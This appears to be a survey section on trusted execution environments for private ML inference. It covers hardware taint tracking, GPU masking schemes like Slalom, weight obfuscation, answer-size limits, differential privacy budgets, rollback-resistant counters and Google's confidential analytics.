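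A sandbox treats everything the program writes after reading a secret as secret, and allows only one route out. This is too strict for an enclave that has to save files or exchange messages with the host while it works. Taint tracking can let ordinary data through and stop only what derives from a secret, but doing this in software is often slow. Allaqband and colleagues cite overheads above 200% for some earlier defences, and they built the tracking into the processor instead.

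The KingsGuard system assumes that the developer is honest but may make mistakes. An attacker controls the operating system and may exploit bugs in the enclave, but the processor and a small security monitor with the highest privileges must work correctly. KingsGuard could therefore help the company protect its weights from an attacker who exploits a bug in the company's classifier. It would not protect the hospital from a company that wrote the classifier to steal X-rays, because the company decides which data counts as secret and how that data may leave the enclave.

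The developer marks sensitive variables in the source code, and the compiler places them in a separate section of the program. KingsGuard attaches one taint bit to each 64-bit word of memory, with 1 meaning secret. It keeps the bits in a region that the operating system cannot access, where each 4-kilobyte page of data needs 64 bytes of taint bits. Every processor register also has a taint bit, and the hardware updates the bits as the program runs:

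| Instruction | Effect on the taint bit |
|---|---|
| Combine two registers | The result is tainted if either register is tainted |
| Combine a register with a constant | The result takes the register's bit |
| Load a word from memory | The register takes the word's bit |
| Store a register in memory | The word takes the register's bit |

If *a* is secret and *b* is public, *a* + *b* is tainted. If the program then multiplies the sum by another public number and stores the product, the product is tainted too. An encrypted X-ray from outside arrives untainted, but decryption taints it if the developer has marked the key as secret.

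The processor checks every write to memory outside the enclave. It lets untainted data leave, but lets tainted data leave only if the program has reached the write by an authorised path, meaning a sequence of jumps and function calls that the developer has approved for release. Otherwise, the processor writes zeroes in place of the tainted data.

To recognise a path, the processor keeps a running hash. Each time the program jumps, the hardware combines the previous hash with the address the program jumped from, *s*, and the address it reached, *t*:

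*H*ᵢ = hash(*H*ᵢ₋₁, *s*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ)

The hash starts from a fixed value when the program enters the enclave, so it depends on all the jumps since then and their order. A loop contributes once, however often it repeats. Before deployment, the developer works out the permitted paths and stores a list of their final hashes in the program. The security monitor checks a signature on this list and on the taint bits, and refuses to create the enclave if either is missing.

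KingsGuard also controls two indirect ways a program can release data. A program can reveal a secret through the address it accesses, even if it writes nothing. If it uses a secret number to choose a page of outside memory, the operating system can see which page it accessed and work out the number. To prevent this, the processor replaces a tainted outside address with a fixed one. A program can also leave a secret in a hardware register that other programs share. When an enclave writes to such a register, the processor marks the register with the enclave's identifier, and any other program that reads it gets zeroes. Another enclave can overwrite the register, which also replaces the identifier.

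### How KingsGuard stops a stolen session key

Allaqband and colleagues illustrate the path check with a program that encrypts a message using a session key, a temporary key for one conversation. In the hospital's case, the message would be the finding. The program uses one buffer for several purposes, and its normal path has six steps:

1. Copy a key into the buffer.
2. Derive the session key from the buffer's contents.
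3. Encrypt the message with the session key.
4. Compute an authentication code, which lets the recipient detect changes to the message.
5. Copy the protected output into the buffer, replacing the key.
6. Write the buffer to memory outside the enclave.

The developer puts the hash of the path 1–2–3–4–5–6 on the list. The output is tainted because the program computed it from a secret key, but the hash matches at step 6, so the processor removes the taint and releases the output.

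Suppose an attacker exploits a memory bug during step 4. When a function finishes, the program continues from a return address stored in memory. The attacker overwrites this address so that the program goes back to step 1, which copies the session key into the buffer. The attacker then changes the next return address so that the program goes directly to step 6. The path is now 1–2–3–4–1–6.

Both paths end at the same instruction and write 32 bytes from the same buffer, so a check of the destination and length would accept both the session key and the encrypted output. But the running hash differs, so the host receives 32 bytes of zeroes instead of the key.

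### What the hardware costs

Adding KingsGuard to a simple RISC-V processor on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, required 10.8% more logic cells and 12.9% more registers. The path check accounts for most of the additional registers and nearly half of the additional logic, mainly because it needs a circuit to compute hashes. The maximum clock speed stayed the same, and power use rose by 0.9%.

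Small test programs from two sets, Embench and MiBench, ran 5.69% slower on average inside an enclave than outside one. Taint tracking caused about four-fifths of the slowdown on Embench and a third on MiBench. Programs that use memory heavily slowed down more because the taint bits take processor cache space away from ordinary data.

Allaqband and colleagues also used a simulator to test a program that monitors electrical transformers. They deliberately added a bug that let an attacker send unencrypted data out of the enclave, and KingsGuard blocked the leak. It also blocked an attempt to pass the data through a shared register. The program ran 5.55% slower with KingsGuard.

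### An authorised path can still carry the wrong data

KingsGuard checks how the program reached the write but does not examine what the program writes. Suppose a bug makes the classifier read the wrong entry in a table and put another patient's record number in the output. The program makes the same jumps as usual, so the hash matches and KingsGuard lets the record number out.

The treatment of loops creates a similar weakness. In the time-of-check attack described in the previous section, the host makes the copying loop repeat more often, but the hash could stay the same because each loop contributes to it only once. The security monitor also checks the size of data in calls to outside functions, but this would help only if the limit were tight enough. When discussing earlier defences, Allaqband and colleagues acknowledge that attacks of this type can follow the expected path and so escape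 path checks. Yet they include several such attacks among the 12 published leaks they say KingsGuard prevents.

Some secrets can lose their taint bit before they reach the boundary. Under the published rules, a register that loads a word from memory takes that word's taint bit, even if the address was secret. Programs often convert numbers to text by looking up each digit in a public table. If a program converted a secret number this way for a log message, the text would be untainted and could leave without a path check. The paper's table of rules also has no rule for branches, although the paper says its rules cover control flow. If a program sets a public variable to 1 when a diagnosis is positive and to 0 when it is negative, the variable reveals the diagnosis without being computed from it.

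The developer can also make mistakes. A secret they forget to mark can leave freely, and a legitimate path missing from the list produces zeroes instead of an answer. The number of paths can also grow quickly. A program that makes 20 independent yes-or-no choices before it releases a result has more than a million possible paths, and their hashes would occupy about 34 megabytes.

Timing channels are outside KingsGuard's scope, although the researchers showed that the design works with an existing defence against cache attacks, which added 1.93% to the running time on average. KingsGuard also doesn't pad messages to hide their length, as Ryoan does.

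None of the test programs was a neural network, where the taint bit would be much less informative. If the company marks a network's weights as secret, the values in the first layer become tainted, and so does everything computed from them, including the output. The finding then has the same taint bit as the raw weights and the decrypted X-ray, so the processor cannot use the bit to decide which of them may leave. Unlike Ryoan's tags, the bit also does not record whether a secret belongs to the company or the hospital.

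The decision would then depend only on the path. Many networks perform the same operations in the same order for every input, so the list of paths could be short, and the path would reveal little about the result. It could show that the classifier ran all its layers before the write, but it would be the same if the score carried part of a patient's record in its later digits. Preventing that requires limits on the content of the answer.

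Larger models would raise practical problems too. The taint bits for a 5-gigabyte model would take up only about 78 megabytes, but neural networks read large amounts of memory, and the tests do not show how much the extra traffic would slow them down. KingsGuard also tracks data only within the main processor, so sending weights to a GPU would count as a release, and the weights would no longer be tracked there.

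## The view that intermediate results may leave if they are masked

Neural networks run fastest on GPUs, and a GPU outside the TEE can help only if the enclave sends it data. A strict taint check would block that transfer. Supporters of the third view would let intermediate results out once the enclave has masked them with random numbers that it can later remove. The host then does most of the arithmetic on the masked values, from which it can learn nothing about the X-ray.

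### Why designers send unfinished work outside

In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) ran a language model with 3 billion parameters inside an Intel TDX virtual machine, where it was 14 times as slow as on an unprotected GPU. On the same processor without TDX, it was 13 times as slow, so nearly all the slowdown came from running without the GPU and little came from the isolation.

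Smaller TEEs also run out of memory. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) reports that SGX on ordinary PCs offers about 128 megabytes and TrustZone offers 16 to 64 megabytes, while confidential virtual machines have gigabytes and are limited mainly by speed.

GPUs with their own TEE avoid the problem where they are available, but *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of an NVIDIA H100 at about $30,000, compared with less than $2,000 for a consumer RTX 4090. Whether outside hardware is worth using also depends on the model. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that CPUs with special matrix instructions can be more cost-efficient than confidential H100s, but *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) concludes that CPUs cannot move data from memory fast enough for models with 70 billion parameters.

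### Choosing what stays inside

Li and colleagues compare splitting a network to splitting an ordinary app between the TEE and the REE. If the designers choose the sensitive part well, someone who controls the device should learn no more about the model than they could by querying it. The trusted computing base also shrinks, since it no longer has to include the GPU and its drivers.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, found five ways of choosing the split and tested one system of each kind:

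| What stays in the TEE | Example | Setting in the test |
|---|---|---|
| The layers nearest the output | DarkneTZ | The last layer |
| The layers nearest the input | Serdab | The first four layers |
| The largest weights | Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights |
| Randomly chosen layers | SOTER | 20% of layers, with the others multiplied by a secret number |
| The non-linear steps | ShadowNet | All of these steps, with disguised weights outside |

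The first three leave many of the weights outside in readable form. Their designers assumed that a thief could do little with these weights, but later attacks disproved this.

A typical layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, a linear step, and then applies a simple non-linear function to each result, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The multiplications take nearly all the time, so an enclave can hand them over and keep only the non-linear steps. In VGG16, an image classifier, the non-linear steps account for about 1.5% of the computation.

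### How Slalom masks a layer

Most later designs start from *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), which keeps the non-linear steps in the enclave and sends every matrix multiplication to a GPU on the same machine. Let *W* be a layer's weights and *x* its input.

1. Before any request arrives, the enclave generates a list of random numbers *r*, the mask. It computes *Wr* and stores the result, encrypted, outside the enclave.
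2. When the layer's input is ready, the enclave sends *x* + *r* to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns *W*(*x* + *r*).
4. The enclave subtracts *Wr*. Since *W*(*x* + *r*) = *Wx* + *Wr*, this leaves *Wx*.
5. The enclave checks the product and applies the non-linear function. The result is the next layer's input, which gets a new mask.

All the arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a prime, meaning that only the remainder after division by the prime counts. With the prime 97 and *W* = [[2, 3], [1, 4]], one layer could look like this:

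| Quantity | Value | Does the host see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input *x* | (5, 7) | No |
| Mask *r* | (40, 60) | No |
| *x* + *r* | (45, 67) | Yes |
| *W*(*x* + *r*) | (0, 22) | Yes |
| *Wr* | (66, 86) | No |
| Difference, *Wx* | (31, 33) | No |

The GPU's first number is 2 × 45 + 3 × 67 = 291, which is 3 × 97, so the remainder is 0. The enclave then subtracts 66 to get −66 and adds 97 to get 31. Multiplying *W* by (5, 7) directly also gives (31, 33).

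The host cannot work out the input from (45, 67), because exactly one mask would have turned each of the 9,409 possible inputs into (45, 67), and all masks are equally likely. The host learns nothing more from the product (0, 22), because it computed that from numbers it already had. Slalom generates its masks from a short secret seed, so its privacy also depends on the mask generator being secure.

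Computing *Wr* takes as much work as computing *Wx*, but Slalom has the enclave do it beforehand, when nobody is waiting. Tramèr and Boneh recommend this for data that arrives irregularly and needs fast processing when it does. A server that received X-rays around the clock would use up its stored products and have to compute new ones at the enclave's speed.

With the products prepared in advance, Slalom processed 4 to 11 times as many images per second as an enclave working alone, including the time spent checking the GPU's results. An unprotected GPU would have been at least 50 times as fast as the enclave. Slalom was slower than that partly because running VGG16 requires moving more than 50 megabytes between the enclave and the GPU for each image. Rounding the network's values to whole numbers reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

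### Checking the GPU's arithmetic

A hostile host could change the hospital's finding by returning a wrong product. Repeating the multiplication would expose the error but defeat the purpose of using the GPU. Slalom instead compares one number per layer, using a check that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977.

The enclave picks a secret list of random numbers *s*, one for each output of the layer, and computes *sW* in advance. After recovering the output *y*, it multiplies *s* by *y* and *sW* by *x*. If *y* is *Wx*, the two results agree.

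In the example, let *s* = (3, 5), so *sW* = (11, 29). The correct output gives 3 × 31 + 5 × 33 = 258, and the input gives 11 × 5 + 29 × 7 = 258, so both equal 64 modulo 97. If the GPU had returned (0, 23) instead of (0, 22), the enclave would have recovered (31, 34). The output would then have given 69 instead of 64, and the enclave would have rejected the product.

A wrong product passes only if the error cancels, which happens for one in 97 choices of *s*. Slalom draws from about a million values and checks each layer twice, so the host's chance of getting any error past the enclave in a 50-layer network is less than 1 in 22 billion.

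For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, one check takes 8,192 multiplications, while the product itself takes nearly 17 million. The enclave can reuse *s*, unlike the mask, because it sends out nothing computed from *s* except whether a check passed.

### What Slalom hides

Slalom hides the X-ray and every value the network computes from it, but not the weights. The GPU needs *W* to do the multiplication, so the host can copy the whole matrix. It can also see the network's structure and the timing of each exchange. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) points out that protecting the inputs does not protect a private model.

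The design therefore suits a host that owns the model or runs a public one. In the hospital example, the company would hand its classifier to the cloud provider.

### Why masks run out and some steps must come back

The enclave must never use a mask twice. Suppose it masks a second input, (5, 9), with the same *r* and sends (45, 69). The host subtracts the first masked input from the second and gets (0, 2), the difference between the two inputs. If the host knows one input, perhaps because it submitted that image itself, it can calculate *r* and recover the other.

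Language models use up masks quickly because they run all their layers for each token, or piece of a word, that they write. In LLaMA-3 8B, one mask and its product for a single large matrix take about 74 kilobytes, based on the dimensions that Saini and colleagues give. Masking one such matrix in each of the 32 layers would take about 2.4 gigabytes for 1,000 tokens.

Computing the products on demand is no better. Saini and colleagues measured a delay of 187 seconds before the first token, which a common shortcut reduced to 3.61 seconds. With this shortcut, the enclave prepares a fixed set of masks, say ten, and their products, then mixes them in random proportions each time it needs a new mask. But any eleven masks made this way can be combined so that they cancel out, just as a single mask cancels when the enclave uses it twice. Saini and colleagues used this weakness to recover protected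 weights.

Non-linear steps have to return to the enclave because subtraction no longer removes the mask. For example, if the input is −3 and the mask is 5, the masked value in ordinary arithmetic is 2. ReLU leaves both 2 and 5 unchanged, so subtracting gives −3, but the correct answer is 0.

Attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, multiplies two matrices that both depend on the prompt, so the enclave has no fixed *W* with which to compute a product in advance. Batan Arachchige and colleagues keep this step inside the enclave. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) gives it to the GPU and has the enclave check selected results, but leaves combining these checks with secrecy to future research.

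### Masks for language models

Slalom's rounding does more harm in language models, where one changed token can alter everything that follows. Batan Arachchige and colleagues applied Slalom's masking to Llama-3.2-3B and compared 100 answers with those of the unprotected model. No answer was identical to the original, and only about 20% of the tokens matched, although the meaning usually stayed close.

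Random noise in the model's normal number format replaced the whole-number masks. Each mask was still used only once, and the enclave still subtracted its effect. With moderate noise, 84 of the 100 answers were identical to the originals, and with a tenth of that noise, all 100 were. The system ran nearly twice as fast as the model inside TDX. Some masking was necessary, because an attacker could reconstruct about 80% of a prompt from unmasked values.

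The new masks lack Slalom's near-perfect secrecy. Very large noise would hide more, but subtracting it leaves larger rounding errors. Batan Arachchige and colleagues therefore use differential privacy to set the amount of noise, with epsilon = 1 for each token in each operation at the moderate level. By their own rule for combining guarantees, epsilon reaches 10 for a 100-token prompt in a single operation, and up to about 130 for one pass through the model's 169 outsourced operations. At that value, the formal guarantee offers practically no protection. The researchers accept this because a stricter setting would require overwhelming noise. They rely instead on their finding that a trained attacker recovered almost nothing from the masked values.

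*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) mixes tokens together instead of adding noise. The trusted side arranges the values for a batch of tokens as the rows of a matrix *H* and multiplies it by a secret random matrix *A*. The GPU receives *AH*, multiplies it by the weights *W*, and returns *AHW*. The trusted side then multiplies by the inverse of *A* to get *HW*. Each batch uses a new *A*, and the method doesn't require computing products of the weights in advance.

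This method suits data centres with a few confidential GPUs and many ordinary ones. The extra computation added about 20–30% overhead in a small benchmark, though moving the data took far longer in the full prototype. Mixing also leaks some information. If *A* is a pure rotation, which is the fastest kind to undo, the host can still calculate how the columns of *H* vary together. Belikov and Fedotov obscure these relationships by adding random rows, about 5% of the batch.

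### Disguising the weights as well

When a company installs its model on a customer's phone or laptop, the weights are the main secret. The company could mask them as Slalom masks inputs, by giving the GPU *W* + *R*, where *R* is a matrix of random numbers. The enclave would then subtract *Rx* from the GPU's result. But it cannot compute *Rx* in advance, because *x* arrives only with the request, and computing *Rx* at that point takes as long as computing *Wx*. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, call this approach secure but self-defeating.

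Practical schemes use disguises with a simple structure, so that the enclave can undo them cheaply. Zhou and colleagues reduce seven published systems to four basic methods:

| Change to the weights | How the enclave recovers the output | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Alter a small fraction of them | Subtract the effect of the altered weights | NNSplitter, Magnitude |
| Add a matrix built from a few secret vectors | Subtract its effect with a few small products | LoRO, ArrowCloak |
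| Shuffle the rows | Put the outputs back in order | TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak |
| Multiply the rows by secret numbers | Divide the outputs by the same numbers | SOTER, TSQP, ArrowCloak |

This example uses the earlier matrix, but in ordinary arithmetic. The enclave multiplies the row (2, 3) by 10 and the row (1, 4) by 20, then swaps them. The GPU receives [[20, 80], [20, 30]] and, for the input (5, 7), returns (660, 310). The enclave swaps the two numbers back and divides them by 10 and 20, which gives (31, 33) again.

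The GPU never receives the original weights, but the ratios within each row remain. The row (20, 80) still has the proportions of (1, 4). Many private models start from a public one and change it only slightly, so a thief can match the masked rows to public rows with similar proportions.

ArrowCloak hides the proportions by adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each row. For instance, adding 4 × (1, 2) to (2, 3) gives (6, 11), and the GPU returns 107. The enclave calculates 19 for (1, 2) on the same input, subtracts 4 × 19 from 107 and gets 31. Using one vector for all the rows adds little work, but it leaves a pattern across them that Zhou and colleagues and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) both used to break the scheme.

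Zhou and colleagues propose two further disguises, one that mixes a few rows with each other and another that changes rows and columns together. Their own attack failed against the combination, but they did not adapt it to the new design and do not claim the design is secure in general. *MirageNet* (2026), which protects image classifiers, places fake filters among the real ones as decoys.

All these systems still exchange data with the enclave at successive layers. In *Amulet*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) remove most of that traffic by disguising the entire network in advance, including the non-linear steps. They multiply each weight matrix on both sides by secret random matrices and rearrange the values for the non-linear functions so that the GPU can compute those too. The enclave only masks the input and unmasks the final result, however many layers the network has. Inference took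 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as it did without protection, but was 8 to 9 times as fast as running everything in the enclave. The largest model they tested was GPT-2, which is small by current standards.

*SecureInfer* (Nayan and Zhang, 2025) keeps more of its model, LLaMA-2, inside the enclave. The SGX enclave runs the non-linear steps, parts of the attention mechanism and the LoRA adapters. These adapters are small sets of weights that a company trains to adapt a general model to its own task. The GPU performs the other matrix multiplications on encrypted values. If the general model is public, the adapters hold most of what the company needs to hide, and they are small enough to stay in the enclave.

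## The view that the answer itself must be limited

Even if the enclave runs the approved classifier in a sandbox and its encrypted answers reach only the hospital, the hospital can still copy the classifier by collecting enough correct answers. Supporters of this view therefore want the release policy to also govern what the answers contain.

*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) applied this reasoning to a model that runs in an enclave on the customer's own computer. The customer's data never leave that computer, and the company keeps its weights secret. Because the customer could still learn about the model from its answers, *MLCapsule* combined the enclave with defences against model stealing, reverse engineering and membership inference (working out from a model's answers whether a particular record was in its training data).

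### Counting the bits in an answer

The simplest way to limit the answer is to reduce the number of values it can take. An answer with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits, whatever the program does with its input. A yes-or-no answer, for example, carries at most one bit.

Android phones come close to this minimum when they check a fingerprint. Android requires phone makers to keep identifiable fingerprint data inside the TEE, and the app that requested the check receives only a match or no-match result.

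A diagnosis needs more than one bit. Suppose the company's classifier distinguishes 1,000 findings and computes a 32-bit score for each. The most that one answer can carry depends on how much of this the enclave releases:

| What the enclave releases | Most information in one answer |
|---|---|
| Whether the patient has pneumonia | 1 bit |
| The likeliest finding, without a score | About 10 bits |
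| The likeliest finding and its score to two decimals | About 17 bits |
| The five likeliest findings and their scores to two decimals | About 83 bits |
| All 1,000 scores to two decimals | About 6,700 bits |
| All 1,000 scores in full | 32,000 bits |

The enclave itself has to narrow the answer before encrypting it. If the hospital's software rounded the scores after decrypting them, the hospital would already have all 32,000 bits.

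These ceilings matter most when the program is faulty or malicious. A network with 25 million 32-bit weights contains 800 million bits. A program could hide all the weights in 25,000 answers if it released every score in full, but it would need about 80 million answers if it could release only the most likely finding.

A ceiling on output gives weaker protection against a customer who trains a copy of the model on its honest answers, because the copy can be useful without matching the original weights. The ceiling also does not account for harm, since one bit is enough to disclose that a patient has cancer.

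### Named fields at a set precision

When a result has several parts, a policy can list the fields that may leave and set the precision of each. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, specify a record for this purpose, the DisclosureEnvelope. They have in mind a company whose AI agents change engineering designs and run simulations on confidential data. For each protected asset, the record states:

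- which fields are sensitive
- where computation on the asset may take place
- whether anyone may see the raw asset
- how detailed the results may be
- how to remove identities or combine values before release
- what proof the system must provide.

Only the fields and statistics that the record explicitly permits may leave. In one example, engineers may use a confidential file of material properties in a cooling simulation but may not export the properties. The system returns only the highest temperature and the pressure drop, or preset error bounds. The simulation could run in a TEE, but Wang and colleagues keep attestation separate from the decision to release a result.

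A result computed from several assets inherits the restrictions of all of them. If the hospital allows its X-rays to be used for diagnosis and teaching, and the company allows its weights to be used for diagnosis and benchmarking, the finding may be used only for diagnosis. Renaming or converting the file does not remove the restriction. The system also withholds the result if it lacks the information to decide whether its release is allowed.

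A fixed list of fields becomes less effective when the recipient can ask repeatedly. An engineer who simulated many designs with the same material could estimate its hidden properties from the returned temperatures.

*Confidentiality enforcement by hybrid control of information flows* (Biskup, Tadros and Zarouali, 2017) addresses this problem by taking earlier answers into account. The work does not involve TEEs, but an enclave could apply the same idea. Before each release, a monitor works out what the recipient could infer from the new value and everything it has already received. If the recipient could infer a confidential fact, the monitor substitutes a more general value. For example, a recipient might already know that a patient attends the chest clinic but must not learn that the patient has lung cancer. The monitor could then replace "tumour" with "abnormal finding".

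The data owner has to tell the monitor what the recipient might know from other sources. If the recipient knows more than the owner assumed, the monitor may release a value that reveals the secret.

### Minimum group sizes

Some recipients need only statistics. The company might want to know how many of the hospital's patients had each finding, so it can improve the classifier. A common rule is to release a count only if it covers at least *k* people.

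*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that defeat a minimum group size when the operator chooses which records go in. If the minimum is 20 patients, the operator could request the number of pneumonia cases among 60 patients, then repeat the request without one of them. If the answers are 41 and 40, the omitted patient has pneumonia, even though both groups were large enough.

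The operator could also submit one real record with 19 invented ones, all marked healthy. A count of 1 then reveals the real patient's diagnosis. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Because of this risk, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) recommends minimum group sizes only where the customer trusts whoever routes the data. The Google system it describes did not yet offer this feature, but its developers planned to add it.

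### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects each person even if every other record is fake, because one person's data hardly changes the probability of any result. Hynes, Cheng and Song (2018), in *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data*, state the condition for a procedure *A* as follows:

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *R*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *R*] + δ

Here *D* and *D*′ are any two datasets that differ in one entry, and *R* is any set of possible results. A smaller epsilon (ε) gives stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, and the simplest methods set it to zero.

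Suppose the hospital wants to release its number of pneumonia patients with ε = 0.5, and the true number is 40. One patient can change the count by at most 1, so the count's sensitivity is 1. The enclave divides the sensitivity by ε to get a noise scale of 2. It then draws a random number *x* from the Laplace distribution with probability density proportional to *e*^(−|*x*|/2) and adds it to the count. The noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the released number is within 5 of the true number about 92% of the time.

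If the enclave releases 43, the noise was 3. If one more patient had been ill, the noise would have been 2, which is about 1.65 (*e*^0.5) times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular patient had pneumonia could therefore be at most 62% certain after this release. The limit also holds in the Sybil attack, because the enclave adds the same noise to a count with 19 invented patients.

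The protection weakens with each new release. Under basic composition, the simplest rule for combining guarantees, the epsilons add up:

| Releases with ε = 0.5 | Total epsilon | Highest certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

Independent noise averages out. The average of 20 noisy counts has a standard deviation of about 0.63, so a difference of one patient begins to show. More refined methods of accounting for privacy loss give lower totals, but the total still grows with each count released.

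Using the same noise every time would not solve the problem. Eichner and colleagues point out that the operator could then run the count with and without one patient and subtract the results, which would cancel the noise and leave that patient's exact contribution. The system therefore has to limit how often each record enters a calculation.

Differential privacy works for statistics about many people but not for the finding on one X-ray. If changing the patient's X-ray hardly changed the finding, the finding would be useless to the doctor.

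Training a model also combines many people's records, so the same method can protect the patients in the classifier's training data. Hynes and colleagues built an early system for this called Myelin. It trains a network inside an SGX enclave on data from several owners, such as clinics. For each training example, the enclave computes how the weights should change and shrinks that change if it exceeds a fixed size. It adds random noise before it updates the weights. Attestation lets each clinic check that the enclave performs these steps.

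Hynes and colleagues trained two image classifiers with differential privacy (ε = 4, δ = 0.00001), which lowered their accuracy by 1.6 and 5.1 percentage points. The privacy guarantee covers the finished weights and anything computed from them, so customers could query the models without limit and without weakening the protection for the patients in the training data. The company's weights still need other protection, because differential privacy does not stop a customer from copying the model.

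### A budget that the host cannot reset

A release budget caps how much the enclave can release in total, for example at 20 noisy counts. To enforce the cap, the enclave has to keep a tally of what it has released, which it normally seals and stores on the host's disk.

Sealing prevents the host from changing "20 used" to "0 used", but it does not prevent rollback. If the host returned an old file recording "0 used", the enclave would release another 20 counts. The host could also start two copies of the enclave from a file with "19 used". In this forking attack, each copy would release what should have been the last count.

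A monotonic counter can prevent both attacks. It is a number in protected hardware, or in a trusted service, that can go up but never down. In the simplest design, the counter itself records the number of releases:

1. The enclave reads the counter and refuses the request if the value is 20.
2. Otherwise, it raises the counter by one. If two copies try to raise it from 19 to 20, only one succeeds.
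3. The copy that succeeded releases the answer.

If the enclave released the answer first, the host could cut the power before the counter changed. In the order shown, a power failure can deprive the hospital of an answer but cannot give anyone an extra one. If the enclave must store more than a single number, it can seal the counter's current value with the rest of its data. After a restart, it rejects any file whose value does not match the counter.

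Google's designs use a ledger, a long-running program in a TEE that holds the decryption keys for users' data and the record of how often each upload has contributed to a result. Both exist only in the ledger's memory. If the operator restarts the ledger to erase the record, the keys disappear too, and nobody can decrypt the data.

If Google ran a single ledger, a crash would also destroy the keys. Google therefore runs several copies in separate TEEs, as Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) explain in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*. The copies use Raft, an established protocol, to agree on one sequence of updates. According to Eichner and colleagues, an earlier system, ElephantDP, protected a similar budget against rollback and forking. ElephantDP served a single data owner, whereas Google needed to collect data from many phones.

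The record can be very short. According to Cheu and colleagues, a single entry might mark all data from before a certain date as having no budget left. The operator can read these entries but not alter them.

### Google's confidential analytics

Google first used this design in Gboard, its Android keyboard, to find new words that many people type. Programs in TEEs limit how many words each phone can contribute, sum the counts and add noise. They release only words whose noisy count exceeds a threshold, so a name or password that one person typed is very unlikely to appear.

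Google's earlier system had each phone add noise before uploading anything, and it guaranteed only ε = 10 per phone per day against a server that inspected individual uploads. The TEE lets Google add noise once, to the total, and the new guarantee is ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, per phone per week. One phone's data can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of about three at most. Van Overveldt and Ramage report that the new system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

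In October 2025, Google extended the design to questions that require a language model. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe its use in Recorder, an app for Pixel phones that transcribes speech. The developers wanted to know what people record, such as reminders or business meetings, without reading any transcripts. For users who have agreed to help improve the app, the process works as follows:

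1. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches an access policy. The policy names the programs that may process the transcript, sets epsilon and delta, and limits how many results the upload may contribute to. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log lists both the policy and the software that manages the keys.
2. The key service, Google's later version of the ledger, gives the decryption key only to the programs that the policy names.
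3. Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, assigns the transcript to a topic inside a TEE. The program resets the model after each upload, so one transcript cannot affect how the model classifies the next.
4. Other programs in TEEs add up the topics and add noise. Any partial totals that pass between machines are encrypted.
5. The final result also leaves encrypted. The key service gives Google the key to read it only after recording that the uploads have been used.

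Google's analysts can change the model's prompt without a new privacy review. Even if a prompt were written to single out one user, that user's transcript could change only one upload's contribution to the noisy totals. This is a major advantage over reviewing the whole program, because reviewers don't have to predict what the language model will write. They need to check only that the model processes each upload separately and that its output goes through the noisy count.

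*Urania* (2025) makes the same argument about CLIO, a system for studying how people use Anthropic's Claude. CLIO uses a language model to summarise conversations and leave out private details, so its privacy depends on how well the model does this. *Urania* also uses language models, for example to extract keywords, but its privacy guarantee comes from differential privacy and does not depend on how well the models work.

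Even a setting that controls the noise can leak information. To choose the noise level, Google's system estimates how many topics a typical upload covers, using the 83rd percentile. Cheu and colleagues show that calculating this figure exactly could reveal information about a single upload. Suppose Alice's upload covers either one harmless topic or that topic and an embarrassing one. The operator mixes it with 82 fake uploads that cover one topic and 17 that cover two. The 83rd percentile is then 1 if Alice's upload covers one topic and 2 if it covers both. The system therefore adds noise to this estimate too and calculates it from a separate share of the uploads.

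The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as one unit. Lagzdin and Ramage give ε = 1 per user for the Recorder results, but Cheu and colleagues say the system treats each upload as a separate unit. A per-user guarantee then depends on how often the phone uploads. If one person contributed ten uploads to the same result, their combined epsilon could reach 10. Cheu and colleagues planned to let the system group uploads by user and time period.

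The system also has no protection yet against leaks through message lengths, timing or memory access. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a later version that adds a layer of cryptography, so the confidentiality of individual uploads no longer depends entirely on the TEE.

### Language models as trusted intermediaries

A language model can also answer questions for people who don't trust each other. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose running one in a "Trusted Capable Model Environment". The participants give the model their private data, and it returns only an answer in a form they agreed on beforehand.

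Their simplest example is an old puzzle in cryptography, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The participants agree on four things:

- the model
- a prompt that asks it to write "first" if the first number is bigger and "second" otherwise
- an input rule that accepts only 32-bit whole numbers
- an output rule that accepts only the words "first" and "second".

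The output rule limits the answer to one bit. If someone tricked the model into trying to reveal a number, the filter would still block everything except the two permitted words. Shumailov and colleagues suggest running the filter in a separate TEE, so the limit doesn't have to depend on the model's behaviour.

Cryptographers can already solve this puzzle without a language model. The proposal is meant for tasks that involve unstructured text or have no precise mathematical definition, for which cryptographic methods are currently too slow. For these tasks, participants have to trust the model to give the right answer. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker than cryptographic proofs and rest partly on practical assumptions about the model.

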